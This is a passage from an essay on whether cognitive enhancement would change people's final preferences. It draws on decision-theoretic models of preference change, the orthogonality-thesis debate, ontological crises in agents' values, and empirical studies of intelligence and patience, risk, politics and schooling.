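New information can also change a final preference without giving a reason for the change. Suppose a man who loves dancing learns that his wife has died, and never wants to dance again. If he danced only to be with her, his preference was derived, and the news removed his reason for dancing. But he may have loved dancing for its own sake, in which case grief changed a final preference. So if an enhanced person reads a great deal and then wants different things, we can't conclude that only derived preferences have changed.

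### Change without new information

Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, describe changes in preference that learning doesn't seem to explain. A businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity. A workaholic falls ill and changes priorities. A poor person gradually becomes rich and stops caring how things affect the poor, despite remembering everything about poverty. This last change is especially hard to explain by learning, because the person hasn't gained or lost any fact that would account for it. Dietrich and List suggest that options have many features, that only some of these motivate a person at any one time, and that preferences change when different features become motivating.

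*Where do preferences come from?* (Dietrich and List, 2010) develops this idea with an example about cakes that are either sweet or not, and either healthy or not. A person compares two cakes by listing which of the currently motivating properties each one has. A fixed "weighing relation" then ranks the lists. In this example, it ranks sweet and healthy first, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither.

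| What currently motivates the person | Resulting preferences |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, then plain healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then plain unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | Either sweet cake over either plain one |
| Health only | Either healthy cake over either unhealthy one |
| Neither | Indifferent between all four |

A single weighing relation therefore produces four different sets of preferences. Dietrich and List defend the model with two axioms. Under the first, a person is indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. Under the second, her preference between two options stays the same when a new property that neither option has starts to motivate her.

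Their 2011 version allows for features that come in degrees, such as price. They prove that if at least three features can make a difference, similar axioms hold exactly when the utility of an option x is a sum:

u(x) = v₁(x₁) + v₂(x₂) + …

Here each v is the value of one feature, and the sum includes only the features that currently motivate the person. Suppose harmful coffee was worth 0 to Nora because she valued the taste at 10 and the harm at −10. If the harm stopped motivating her, harmful coffee would be worth 10, and she would choose coffee over tea no matter how likely the harm was. She would still say, if asked, that coffee was probably bad for her.

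Enhancement could plausibly change preferences in this way. Someone with a better working memory might keep more considerations in mind at once. For example, a man who eats lamb because he never thinks of the animal at dinner might begin to think of it. Whether this gives him a new preference is partly a question of terminology. His weighing relation has not changed, and he would have made the same choice on any earlier evening if he had thought of the animal.

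However, the weighing relation is itself much like a preference, and Dietrich and List treat it as fixed. Under the relation in the table, no shift of attention could make someone prefer a plain unhealthy cake to a sweet unhealthy one, yet people do sometimes stop liking sweet things. A model of how enhancement affects preferences would need to allow for such changes too.

The philosopher Richard Bradley has a more permissive theory. His *Becker’s thesis and three models of preference change* compares three ways to explain a new preference. Classical conditioning attributes it entirely to new information. Jeffrey conditioning also lets a person's prior beliefs change. Generalised conditioning lets her fundamental desires change as well.

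Generalised conditioning works out what else should change once one desire has changed. Suppose that having a biscuit used to add 1 to the value of harmful coffee for Nora. When harmful coffee rises from 0 to 7, the rule keeps the difference of 1, so harmful coffee with a biscuit rises from 1 to 8. In symbols, if V gives the old values and W the new ones, and the change starts with α, then

W(α and β) = W(α) + [V(α and β) − V(α)]

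The value of coffee in general is again an average over the possibilities, which gives the 7.6 in the first table. In *The kinematics of belief and desire*, Bradley (2007) describes changing one's preferences as a matter of judgement and making up one's mind, rather than a mechanical result of fixed desires and new information.

Other theorists have adapted the AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson. According to AGM, someone who accepts a new belief should give up no more of her old beliefs than consistency requires. *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences* (Haret and Wallner, 2021) applies the same principle to rankings. Suppose a man prefers meat to fish and fish to lentils, and then adopts a moral rule that puts lentils above meat. If he keeps both old preferences, his ranking becomes circular. He can keep meat above fish, which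 gives the order lentils, meat, fish, or keep fish above lentils, which gives fish, lentils, meat. He can also drop both and hold only that lentils are better than meat.

Haret and Wallner solve this by supposing that he also ranks his comparisons and gives up the one he cares less about keeping. Such a ranking would settle many of the ties that arise when someone repairs inconsistent preferences by making the fewest changes. But an enhancement could alter the ranking too.

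Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Bradley's theory with an earlier AGM-style model by Sven Ove Hansson. Grüne-Yanoff objects that Bradley's theory is unrealistic and that it neglects an important way in which preferences change. For the question of enhancement, a more basic limitation is that both approaches start with a changed preference and work out its consequences, so neither can predict whether a treatment would make Nora mind the harm less.

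### Can reasoning change final preferences?

David Hume argued in 1739 that reasoning alone helps people get what they want but cannot give them new final preferences. Nora may learn by reasoning that coffee damages the heart, but this will motivate her to drink less only if she already wants a healthy heart. Hume's claim is only about reasoning, though, and a drug that improves someone's reasoning may also affect her brain in other ways.

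Bostrom (2012) makes a related claim in *The Superintelligent Will* about possible minds, mainly artificial ones. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. According to his orthogonality thesis, how intelligent a mind is puts almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it can have. For example, a machine could be brilliant at planning and have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal. There are minor exceptions. A very simple mind may have too little memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to become less intelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

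Hume's view supports the thesis, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate people on their own, an intelligent agent might never acquire them, or might have a desire strong enough to override them.

The orthogonality thesis implies that there could be a mind with Nora's values and far greater intelligence, but not that any particular drug or implant would turn Nora into that mind. It might instead make her just as intelligent as that mind but with different values. Similarly, any adult height can go with any hair colour, but many fair-haired children become darker as they grow. The thesis therefore doesn't show that human values would survive enhancement, and Bostrom himself warns that uploading a person, or later enhancing the upload, could easily corrupt the person's goals. The thesis is more useful against the argument that enhanced people would be sure to have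 good values because great intelligence always brings benevolence.

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues that intelligence and final goals are less independent than Bostrom supposes. The argument starts from what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma, which is that it seems impossible to learn a final goal. If someone revises a final goal because it fails to meet some standard, then meeting that standard seems to have been her real final goal all along. If she had no standard, the revision was arbitrary and she learned nothing.

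Yet people seem to do so. When Ebenezer Scrooge comes to value warm cheer over money, most readers think his values have changed and he is better for it. Petersen responds to the objection that Scrooge always wanted happiness and merely found a better way to get it. He argues, following Aristotle, that happiness is too vague to guide anyone until they have a clearer idea of what it involves.

Petersen's solution is that people make vague goals more definite by looking for the version that best fits everything else they want and believe. For example, a father who wants his daughter to have a good life has to decide whether that means mainly a safe life or one in which she takes risks for things she loves. His other wishes and his knowledge of her will push him towards an answer. When he reaches it, there may be no sharp distinction between finding out what he wanted and coming to want something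 new. Coherence guides his reasoning, but it is too formal to count as another goal.

Petersen then applies the argument to machines. He argues that a superintelligence with a complex goal would have to learn that goal through coherence reasoning. It would find no sharp line between its own future selves and other agents that carry on its goals, or between its goals and those of the people who made it. It would therefore look for coherence among everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks plausibly amounts to ethical reasoning. He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences would automatically be ethical, and allows that the argument might fail for a machine whose goal was simple enough for programmers to specify in advance.

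The early steps are more persuasive, and they apply to people too. Few human final preferences are simple, so better reasoners would probably fill in the details differently. But coherence still leaves much undecided. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a Caligula who consistently aims at as much suffering as possible. Better reasoning would help this Caligula pursue his aim without changing it.

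Petersen and Bostrom also disagree about a case invented by Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. Bostrom thinks this man could still be highly intelligent. Petersen responds with Hortense, the philosopher Sharon Street's version of him. To save on anaesthetic, Hortense books painful surgery for a Tuesday. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will be horrified and try to cancel, so she might need to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Better planning would only make the conflict more elaborate, so a cleverer Hortense would have a reason to give up her preference. But Street also describes someone who stays perfectly calm when in pain on Tuesdays. This person's indifference causes no conflict, so greater intelligence would not give them a reason to give it up.

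Some arguments are meant to undermine values directly. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) discuss arguments that our values are unjustified because natural selection shaped them without tracking moral truth. They compare this to learning that someone gave you a pill to make you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief could still be true, but you would no longer have grounds for it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer use an argument of this kind against egoism, but hold that it does not undermine universal benevolence.

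An enhanced person might follow such arguments more easily and take them more seriously. How much they should change her preferences depends on what those preferences are based on. A man who favours his own children because he thinks morality requires it could lose that belief, and the preference with it. If he favours them simply because he loves them, an evolutionary explanation of that love gives him no reason to give up a belief on which the preference depends, because there isn't one.

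### Discovering a preference or forming one

In a discussion on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov and Wei Dai disagreed about what happens when an argument seems to change someone's values. Nesov held that a person's preference can be completely fixed even though she doesn't know everything it implies. He compared it to a computer program. The code already determines whether the program will eventually stop, but someone could read the code and run the program for years without finding out. In his view, a good argument is like a step in a calculation that brings her closer to an already determined answer. Nesov accepted that people also respond to arguments irrationally and can end up further from their original preference, so listening to moral arguments carries a risk as well as a benefit.

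Wei Dai replied that humans, unlike ideally rational agents, have no well-defined preferences, and that arguments can change the preferences people think they have. A person could imitate such an agent by refusing to hear any more arguments and filling the gaps in her preferences at random, but Wei Dai saw no sense in that. A third participant added that hunger, tiredness and recent pleasures affect what people conclude in discussions about morality. On this account, human preferences are not a separate component that stays constant while the rest of the mind works out what they imply.

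A loss of religious faith is a good test of both views, and LessWrong's *Ontological crisis* gives it as a clear example of a person having to rebuild her preferences to fit a new picture of the world. Suppose two believers, Agnes and Ruth, both pray every day and look after a sick neighbour. Agnes wants to do good for its own sake, and obeys God because she thinks God knows what is good. Ruth wants to do God's will for its own sake, and looks after the neighbour because she thinks God commands it. They behave in the same way as long as they believe, but then both lose their faith.

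Agnes gives up praying but still visits the neighbour. Nesov's account fits her well. She wanted to do good all along, and she has corrected a mistake about what doing good involves. Anyone who knew her well enough could have predicted the result.

Ruth's final preference now refers to something she thinks doesn't exist. If doing God's will was the only thing she wanted for its own sake, every option is now equally good by that standard, so she should be indifferent between visiting the neighbour and staying in bed. Real people who lose their faith rarely become indifferent to everything. They have other attachments, and they form new preferences from these, their habits, and whatever they happen to read or hear next. Wei Dai's account seems to describe Ruth more accurately.

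Nesov could answer that Ruth's brain already contained dispositions that determined how she would rebuild her values, just as a program determines what happens in cases its author never considered. But by that standard almost any change is a discovery, including one caused by tiredness. A more useful test is whether the order of events matters. If Ruth would reach the same values whichever books and friends she came across first, it makes sense to say that there was something definite for her to discover. If one novel would make her a humanist and another an egoist, her old preference did not imply either result.

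The test could in principle apply to enhancement too. Some of a person's values may be conclusions she would reach by many routes, and a cleverer mind might just reach them sooner. For values that depend on the route, enhancement would help determine what she ends up wanting. This leaves open whether she should defer to the result.

### When the old concepts no longer fit

Ruth's loss of faith is an ontological shift, a change in the basic concepts a mind uses to describe the world. Designers of artificial agents could face the same problem. An agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms, and then adopt a quantum model of the world in which atoms are not basic objects. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) proposed a way to carry a utility function from an old model into a new one.

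The method matches each state in the new model with one or more states in the old model, and gives it the average of their utilities. If U is the old utility function and φ(y|x) is the weight that the matching gives to old state y when the new state is x, the new utility function is

U′(x) = φ(y₁|x)U(y₁) + φ(y₂|x)U(y₂) + …

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand and wants to be at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five places. The table shows the matching that de Blanc's program found. The last column applies the same matching to a different goal, in which each step to the right is worth 1.

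| Place in the new corridor | Matching place in the old corridor | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if each step right is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about half each | 0 | About 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

To find the matching, the program searched for translations in both directions that let each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible. For example, translating a place from the new model into the old one, predicting the effect of a step to the left, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to the new model's direct prediction. The models should also agree about whether the agent will see the left end, the right end or neither. The best matching loses little information. Translating from the old corridor to the new one and back returns each end to itself, and each of the two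 middle places to itself about 85% of the time.

The answer is sensible because the two corridors have nearly the same structure. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would be impractical for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's senses and possible actions stay the same, which might not be true of a person with a brain implant.

Colthurst (2013) objected that the translated utility function would look like a staircase. If the old model treated ten of the new states as one, all ten would get the same utility, and utility would jump at the next group. One reply was that the matching is probabilistic, so the averages can change gradually, as they do at the third place in the corridor. That deals with the jumps, but the old preferences may still contain nothing to guide a choice among the ten states. Suppose a woman wants her happy life to last as long as possible, then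 learns from relativity that a clock on a fast spaceship runs slow compared with clocks on Earth. If she spends her life on the ship, it will last longer by Earth's clocks but no longer by her own watch. She had never had any reason to decide which measure of time she cared about.

Economists have studied a milder change, in which a person keeps her old concepts and adds new ones. In the best-known theory, *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø assume that when someone becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative odds of the old ones stay the same. The Nora who puts the chance of harm from coffee at 0.1 thinks harmless coffee is nine times as likely as harmful coffee. Suppose she then realises for the first time that coffee might make her dependent on it, and gives this a probability of 0.5. The remaining 0.5 divides in the old ratio, with 0.45 for harmless coffee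 and 0.05 for harmful.

If dependence is worth s to her, coffee now has an expected utility of 4.5 + 0.5s. She prefers it to tea only if s is more than 3. Her choice therefore depends on the value of dependence, something she had never thought about, and neither her old preferences nor the theory determines that value.

Karni and Vierø also assume that growing awareness leaves the person's preferences among lotteries over the old outcomes unchanged. This is reasonable when the new possibility is simply added to the list, but less so when a new concept changes how she understands an old outcome. Nora might decide that the pleasure she took in harmless coffee was mostly relief from craving, and no longer value it at 10. The theory therefore describes growing awareness only in cases where the old preferences survive it.

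A commenter in another LessWrong discussion thought that people exaggerate the danger of ontological shifts. Physics students learn in quantum mechanics that the world is fundamentally different from what they had supposed, but they usually keep their taste in art and their interest in sex. This is an everyday observation rather than a study, though it is hard to dispute. It shows that a person's basic picture of reality can change greatly while her preferences stay much the same.

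Other commenters replied that some shifts matter more than others, and mentioned belief in God and ideas about personal identity. The difference may be that quantum mechanics leaves the things people care about in place. A student who learns that her dog is made of quantum fields still has a dog, whereas Ruth has nothing that corresponds to the God she believed in.

The students are also an imperfect guide to enhancement because a physics course doesn't make them vastly more intelligent, and most of them probably use quantum mechanics only in physics. Someone with a much more powerful mind might apply a new theory to everything, including her friendships and her idea of herself. The example is a good reason to expect most final preferences to survive ordinary education, but a weaker reason to expect them to survive an enhancement that changed people's understanding of what a person is, or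 what suffering is.

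## Do more intelligent people want different things?

The easiest way to look for an effect of intelligence on preferences is to compare people who already differ in intelligence. Psychologists usually express the result as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. If IQ correlates at 0.2 with another trait, people one standard deviation above average in IQ are, on average, a fifth of a standard deviation above average on that trait. IQ then accounts for 0.2 squared, or 4%, of the variation in the trait. Most correlations between intelligence and preferences are about this size or smaller.

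### Patience

Psychologists measure patience by offering people a smaller reward soon or a larger one later, such as £50 today or £60 in a month. Someone who takes the £50 is discounting the later reward steeply. *Delay discounting and intelligence* (Shamosh and Gray, 2008) pooled the earlier studies and found a correlation of about −0.23 between intelligence and discounting. More intelligent people are somewhat more willing to wait, but intelligence accounts for only about 5% of the variation. If we picked two people at random, the one with the higher IQ would be more patient about 57% of the time, assuming both traits follow a bell curve.

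*Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) presents the largest survey of such preferences, the Global Preference Survey, which covered 80,000 people in 76 countries. Preferences varied with cognitive ability there too, though the relationships differed somewhat between countries. Participants rated their own ability, so the survey may have overestimated the ability of some confident people.

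Taking the £50 is also weak evidence that someone cares little about her future. She may need the money for rent this week, or doubt that the experimenter will pay in a month. She may not have noticed that an extra £10 on £50 is a return of 20% in a month, far more than any bank would pay. A cleverer woman who cared as much about her future might notice this and wait. Some people may also pick the wrong option by accident, a possibility that has turned out to matter a great deal in research on risk.

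### Risk, and how mistakes can look like caution

A person is risk averse if she prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payoff. In 2010, Thomas Dohmen and colleagues found that people with lower cognitive ability tended to be more risk averse in a representative sample of Germans. Other economists found the same among Chilean school leavers and American trainee truck drivers. *On the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Risk Preference* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2018), a later review, concludes that people with higher ability tend to be less risk averse when taking a risk is to their advantage.

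Intelligence is only weakly linked to risk aversion. *Cognitive ability and risk aversion* (Lilleholt, 2019) combined 97 studies of gambles over gains, with 90,723 participants, and found a small negative correlation. It found no clear link in 12 studies of gambles over losses, or in 41 studies of gambles that mixed gains and losses. Across all three groups the correlation is about −0.05, so the more intelligent of two random people would be the less risk averse about 52% of the time.

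Even this small link may have little to do with preferences. Many of the studies use a list of choices in which the gamble becomes more attractive from one row to the next, and count how often each person plays safe. Suppose that Nora and her brother Tom are both risk neutral, and that each row offers either £10 for certain or a coin toss that pays a prize for heads and nothing for tails. Here are two such lists, with Nora's choices:

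| Row | First list: prize for heads | Nora takes | Second list: prize for heads | Nora takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £16 | £10 | £11 | £10 |
| 2 | £18 | £10 | £12 | £10 |
| 3 | £22 | Coin toss | £13 | £10 |
| 4 | £24 | Coin toss | £14 | £10 |
| 5 | £26 | Coin toss | £15 | £10 |
| 6 | £28 | Coin toss | £16 | £10 |
| 7 | £30 | Coin toss | £18 | £10 |
| 8 | £32 | Coin toss | £22 | Coin toss |
| 9 | £34 | Coin toss | £24 | Coin toss |
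| 10 | £36 | Coin toss | £26 | Coin toss |

Nora plays safe twice on the first list and seven times on the second. Tom wants exactly what she wants, but on each row there is a probability e that his attention lapses and he picks at random. Where Nora takes the £10, Tom takes it with probability 1 − e/2. Where she takes the coin toss, he still takes the £10 with probability e/2. On average, his number of safe choices is

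First list: 2(1 − e/2) + 8(e/2) = 2 + 3e

Second list: 7(1 − e/2) + 3(e/2) = 7 − 2e

If Tom's attention lapses on one row in five, he averages 2.6 safe choices on the first list and 6.6 on the second. An experimenter would conclude from the first list that he is more cautious than Nora, and from the second that he is bolder. His mistakes pull the count towards five, which is what he would average if he picked at random on every row. So if people with lower test scores make more mistakes, they will look risk averse on the first list and adventurous on the second, even if everyone has the same preferences.

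Andersson, Holm and colleagues (2016), in *Risk Aversion Relates to Cognitive Ability*, produced this reversal with real people. They invited a random sample of Danish adults to take part online, and gave them a test of 20 visual puzzles and two lists of choices about a year apart. Each row of a list offered two coin tosses, a safer one with prizes close together and a riskier one with prizes far apart. A risk-neutral person would have chosen the safer toss twice on the first list and five times on the second. Most people are somewhat risk averse, so they would have chosen it more than five times on the second list, and mistakes there would have made them look more willing to take risks.

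In the 2013 working paper, Andersson and colleagues report a correlation between test scores and safe choices of −0.073 on the first list (1,756 people) and 0.114 on the second (1,142 people). The sign also changed among the 905 people with usable answers to both lists. When they estimated each group's error rate along with its taste for risk, higher scores went with fewer errors and had no clear relation to risk aversion. Two personality traits, agreeableness and openness to experience, still predicted risk aversion after this correction. The lists were therefore measuring something about people's preferences, but apparently something unrelated to their test scores.

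Earlier findings fit this explanation. Dohmen's group used a list of twenty choices, and the gamble was better on average in the first fifteen, so a person choosing at random would have looked cautious. Across 30 studies of gambles with stated odds, the average correlation between ability and risk aversion is −0.10 for lists that make random choice look cautious, but close to zero both for balanced lists and for lists that make random choice look bold.

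A drug that only improved Tom's concentration would therefore seem to change his taste for risk, and the direction of the change would depend on the list of choices he was given. Andersson and colleagues point out that the difference between disliking risk and making mistakes also matters for policy. People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. If they dislike risk, they may be better off without shares, but if they are making mistakes, simpler financial products might help them get what they already want. Tests of patience also rely on lists of choices, so some of the correlation of −0.23 may reflect mistakes.

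### Social attitudes, and what siblings can show

Mistakes are a less likely explanation for political differences, because people's answers to many questions point the same way. In *Bright Children Become Enlightened Adults*, Deary, Batty and Gale (2008) studied 7,070 people born in Britain in 1970 who had taken intelligence tests at age ten. At thirty, those with higher childhood scores were more opposed to racism, more supportive of working women, more socially liberal and more trusting of democracy. The researchers call the association strong. Educational qualifications explained part of it, and the social class of people's jobs explained none.

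The tests came twenty years earlier, so the adult attitudes can't have caused the scores, but something else may have caused both. Parents who fill the house with books and argue about politics at dinner might raise their children's scores and also make the children liberal.

Comparing siblings removes some of this confounding, because siblings usually share their parents, home and neighbourhood. If the sibling with the higher IQ also tends to be more liberal, these shared circumstances don't explain why. *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues, 2024) compares siblings from families in Minnesota, many of which had adopted children. The siblings took an IQ test at about fifteen and answered questions about politics at about thirty-two.

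In the whole sample, which included parents, an IQ one standard deviation higher was associated with political views 0.35 standard deviations further to the left. Between siblings, the difference was 0.26, which suggests that shared upbringing explains some of the association but not most of it. The sibling estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.05 to 0.47. It is based on 213 pairs, only 82 of them biological siblings. An earlier study of around 700 Swedish siblings supports the conclusion about upbringing, since the association was about as strong between siblings as in that study's whole sample.

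Siblings still differ in ways that could affect both IQ and politics. One may have had an inspiring teacher, or missed a year of school through illness. They also inherit different genetic variants, some of which might affect both intelligence and political views by separate routes.

To rule out the influence of the teacher and the illness, Edwards and colleagues used polygenic scores, which parents can also use to choose an embryo. A child inherits a random half of each parent's genes. Among children whose parents have the same scores, chance therefore determines which child gets more of the variants associated with intelligence, and no teacher or illness can affect this. If the children who get more of these variants grow up to be more liberal, some effect of the variants is probably responsible.

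The estimated effect of IQ on political views is a polygenic score's effect on those views divided by its effect on IQ. Suppose a score one standard deviation higher raises IQ by 0.3 standard deviations and moves political views 0.15 to the left. If the variants affect politics only by raising IQ, one standard deviation of IQ must move political views by 0.15/0.3, or 0.5. After controlling for the parents' scores, Edwards and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.54.

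That is about twice the sibling estimate, and probably too high. With so few people, the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.3. As Edwards and colleagues acknowledge, a small study tends to reach statistical significance only when chance inflates the estimate. When they also adjusted for education and income, the estimate fell to 0.38 and was no longer reliably different from zero.

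The method also depends on the variants affecting politics only through intelligence, which may not be true. Some of the same variants might make people more open to new experiences, and open people tend to have different politics. Or clever people may tend to marry liberal people, so that their children inherit variants for both traits. Geneticists built the polygenic score by comparing people from different families, so it could include some variants that are correlated with intelligence but don't affect it. *What do polygenic scores really predict?*, from King's College London, reports that about half of the predictive power of polygenic scores for cognitive and educational outcomes comes from differences between families rather than from chance differences in which variants siblings inherit.

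There is reasonable evidence that intelligence makes people in Minnesota somewhat more socially liberal. It is harder to say whether this happens because intelligence changes what they want for its own sake.

### Why the direction varies

On economic questions, higher intelligence does not go with the same views everywhere, though we might expect it to if intelligence changed final preferences directly. *Do Smarter People Have More Conservative Economic Attitudes?* (Jedinger and Burger, 2021) pooled 20 studies with 46,426 participants and found a correlation of 0.07 between ability and conservative economic views. *Higher levels of childhood intelligence predict increased support for economic conservatism* (Lewis and Bates) found an association in the same direction in two British cohorts of more than 7,100 people each, who took intelligence tests at ten or eleven. But in Minnesota, where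 people answered the political questions between 2017 and 2023, those with higher IQs were to the left on economics too.

Edwards and colleagues suggest that party loyalty might explain the reversal. As social issues became more important in politics, intelligent people may have moved left because of their social views and then adopted the left's economic views. The researchers admit that this is speculation, but people do change their views to follow their party. Republican activists' support for price controls rose from 37% to 82% after Richard Nixon introduced them.

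Research on university students also suggests that surroundings matter. In *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?*, Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024) followed 2,769 young people from Minnesota, asking about moral strictness and respect for traditional authority at 17, 24 and 29. Intelligence was not associated with these attitudes at 17, as Petrova (2026) explains in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college*. The teenagers who later went to university were, if anything, slightly more traditional than the others.

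During their twenties the students became less traditional, and those with the highest intelligence scores changed most. People who never went to university became slightly more traditional, and their intelligence made no measurable difference to this change. Among 3,291 of the participants' parents, the link between intelligence and untraditional views was also much stronger in those who had been to university.

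This is compatible with Edwards and colleagues' finding that the link between IQ and political views in their sample weakened only a little when they took account of education. Adjusting for years of education removes the average difference between graduates and everyone else. It doesn't show whether intelligence has the same effect in both groups, so an overall association could still come mostly from the graduates.

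Isen and colleagues think the brightest students may best absorb what their professors teach. Or they may be quicker to notice which opinions carry prestige. On either explanation, the brightest students at a university that taught obedience and tradition might become the most traditional, so intelligence need not favour liberal values in itself. The study can't settle this, because people weren't assigned to university at random, and those who don't go often marry and have children earlier, which may make them more traditional. Still, the study gives good reason to expect that an enhancement's effect on people's values will depend on who teaches them afterwards.

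### Religion and national averages

More intelligent people also tend to be less religious. Miron Zuckerman and colleagues pooled 83 studies in 2020 and found correlations of between −0.20 and −0.23 between intelligence and religious belief. In the 2009 LessWrong debate, a supporter of enhancement argued that intelligence protects people against false beliefs, citing a study of 137 countries by Richard Lynn, John Harvey and Helmuth Nyborg in which countries with higher average IQs had more atheists. The studies Zuckerman pooled are better evidence of a link between intelligence and religious belief because they compare individuals rather than countries.

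A commenter objected that such correlations may only reflect differences between rich and poor countries, since rich countries also have better health care and schools. For example, a rich country might have twelve years of schooling, an average score of 100 and a population that is 40% atheist, while a poor one has four years of schooling, an average score of 85 and a population that is 5% atheist. Wealth and schooling could explain the differences in both scores and atheism, even if intelligence had no effect on belief within either country.

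The same supporter cited a correlation between the average IQs of American states and the quality of their governments. Another commenter pointed out that the researchers had estimated IQ from school tests in maths and reading. States with good governments may run better schools, which would raise those scores.

The Minnesota families, where national wealth can't be the explanation, provide weaker evidence on religion than on politics. IQ differences between siblings clearly predicted authoritarianism and social liberalism but not religiousness. The polygenic score for educational attainment, which also reflects traits other than intelligence, did not clearly predict it either. With so few siblings, a modest effect could easily have gone unnoticed.

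### From differences between people to changes in one person

Many questions in these surveys measure factual beliefs as much as preferences. For example, the Minnesota egalitarianism scale includes the claim that the country would have far fewer problems if wealth were more equal. Two people who care equally about the poor could disagree about that because they have read different economists. The social liberalism scale includes the claim that marijuana should be legal, and whether someone agrees may depend on how much they value freedom or how harmful they think the drug is. The authoritarianism scale comes closer to measuring final preferences, with an item about whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn. But even here, a parent may value obedience only because she thinks it keeps children safe.

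IQ correlated most strongly with authoritarianism, which is some evidence that final preferences differ too. But the researchers did not ask people to explain their answers, so we can't tell how much of any correlation comes from beliefs.

Upbringing is another reason, besides Flynn's comparison with athletics, to doubt that raising a person's score would also give them a high scorer's preferences. A child who scores well at ten will probably spend the next twenty years with different teachers, friends and colleagues from a child who scores badly, and all of them may influence what she wants. An adult who takes a drug that raises his score gets none of this, but a child born from an embryo chosen for a high score would get most of it. Comparing high and low scorers therefore tells us more about embryo selection than about drugs or implants.

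They also provide very little evidence about people far outside the normal range. A sample the size of the one that answered the first Danish list would contain only two or three people with IQs above 145, which is three standard deviations above the mean. tsvibt's goal is seven standard deviations. If the relationship between intelligence and patience stayed linear that far out, someone at that level would be about 1.6 standard deviations more patient than average, a level that roughly 5% of people already exceed. But nobody has tested anyone that intelligent, and the relationship may not stay linear.

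## What happens to preferences when cognition is changed

No study has yet produced a large rise in an adult's intelligence. Researchers have instead studied treatments with smaller effects, such as an extra year at school, a few weeks of memory exercises, a pill that wears off by evening, or a weak electric current applied to the scalp. In the better studies, a law, a lottery or a coin toss decided who got the treatment, so the treated and untreated groups were similar to begin with. We can learn about enhancement from these studies only if we know both whether people's thinking improved and whether their preferences changed, and many studies measured only one.

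### Schooling and test scores

Schooling has the best evidence. Clever children tend to stay in education longer, so comparing graduates with school leavers proves little. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates, covering 615,812 people, from studies that get around this problem in one of three ways:

| Comparison | Average age at the final test | Gain per extra year |
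|---|---|---|
| People with the same earlier test score who then had more or less education | 63 | 1.2 IQ points |
| People who reached leaving age before and after a law kept pupils in school longer | 48 | 2.1 IQ points |
| Children born just before and just after the cut-off date for starting school | 10 | 5.2 IQ points |

The largest figure is the least informative about adults, because Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study that followed those children to adulthood. Nearly half of the tests also covered material that schools teach directly, such as arithmetic. On the other tests the gain was 3.8 points. Changes in schooling law are more informative. Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine between 1955 and 1972, some areas earlier than others. *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability* reports that each extra year added about 3.7 points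 to the scores of more than 100,000 young men on their army entrance test.

The smallest figure may still be too high. If a girl has a cold when she takes a test at age ten, she might score 100 instead of her usual 110. If she then goes to university and scores 110 as an adult, the ten-point difference is wrongly counted as an effect of university. Scores that were too high don't cancel this out, because among children with the same score, those who go on to university are more often the ones whose score was too low. In *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024) corrected for this and for a crude adult test in one of the British datasets that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had used, and estimated the effect of higher education at 0.4 points a year.

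Nobody knows whether the gains keep adding up over many years of school, or whether schooling improves general ability or only particular skills. The gains do seem to last, since Ritchie and Tucker-Drob still detected them in people in their seventies and eighties. Schools may produce the gains by teaching children to concentrate and control themselves. Even if the children reasoned no better than before, that would raise their test scores and change how they choose between a small treat now and a larger one later.

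### Patience, risk and consistency after extra schooling

A public university in Mexico City chooses its students by lottery because its administrators think an entrance exam would favour people with better past opportunities. In 2007, about 40% of the 5,437 new applicants won a place, and the rest had to wait a year. Perez-Arce (2011), in *The Effect of Education on Time Preferences*, treated the lottery as an experiment. About 80% of the winners studied somewhere during the following year, compared with 42% of the losers. In late 2008, interviewers telephoned the applicants and asked 2,344 of them to imagine choosing between a free five-day trip in the coming year and a free seven-day trip the year after. Winners were about eight percentage points more likely to choose the longer trip.

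The interviewers also asked applicants to choose between 20,000 pesos now, about four months' wages for an applicant in full-time work, and 22,000 pesos in a year. On this question the winners were only about three points more patient, which could easily be chance. Perez-Arce suspects that the money question mostly measures how badly someone needs cash. This is supported by the fact that the answers about trips predicted who smoked, while the answers about money didn't. Still, it is a little worrying to trust only the question that gave a result, and Perez-Arce admits that the mismatch makes the finding less conclusive. College may also have had no effect on patience. Many of the losers took jobs, and a year of work may have made them less patient.

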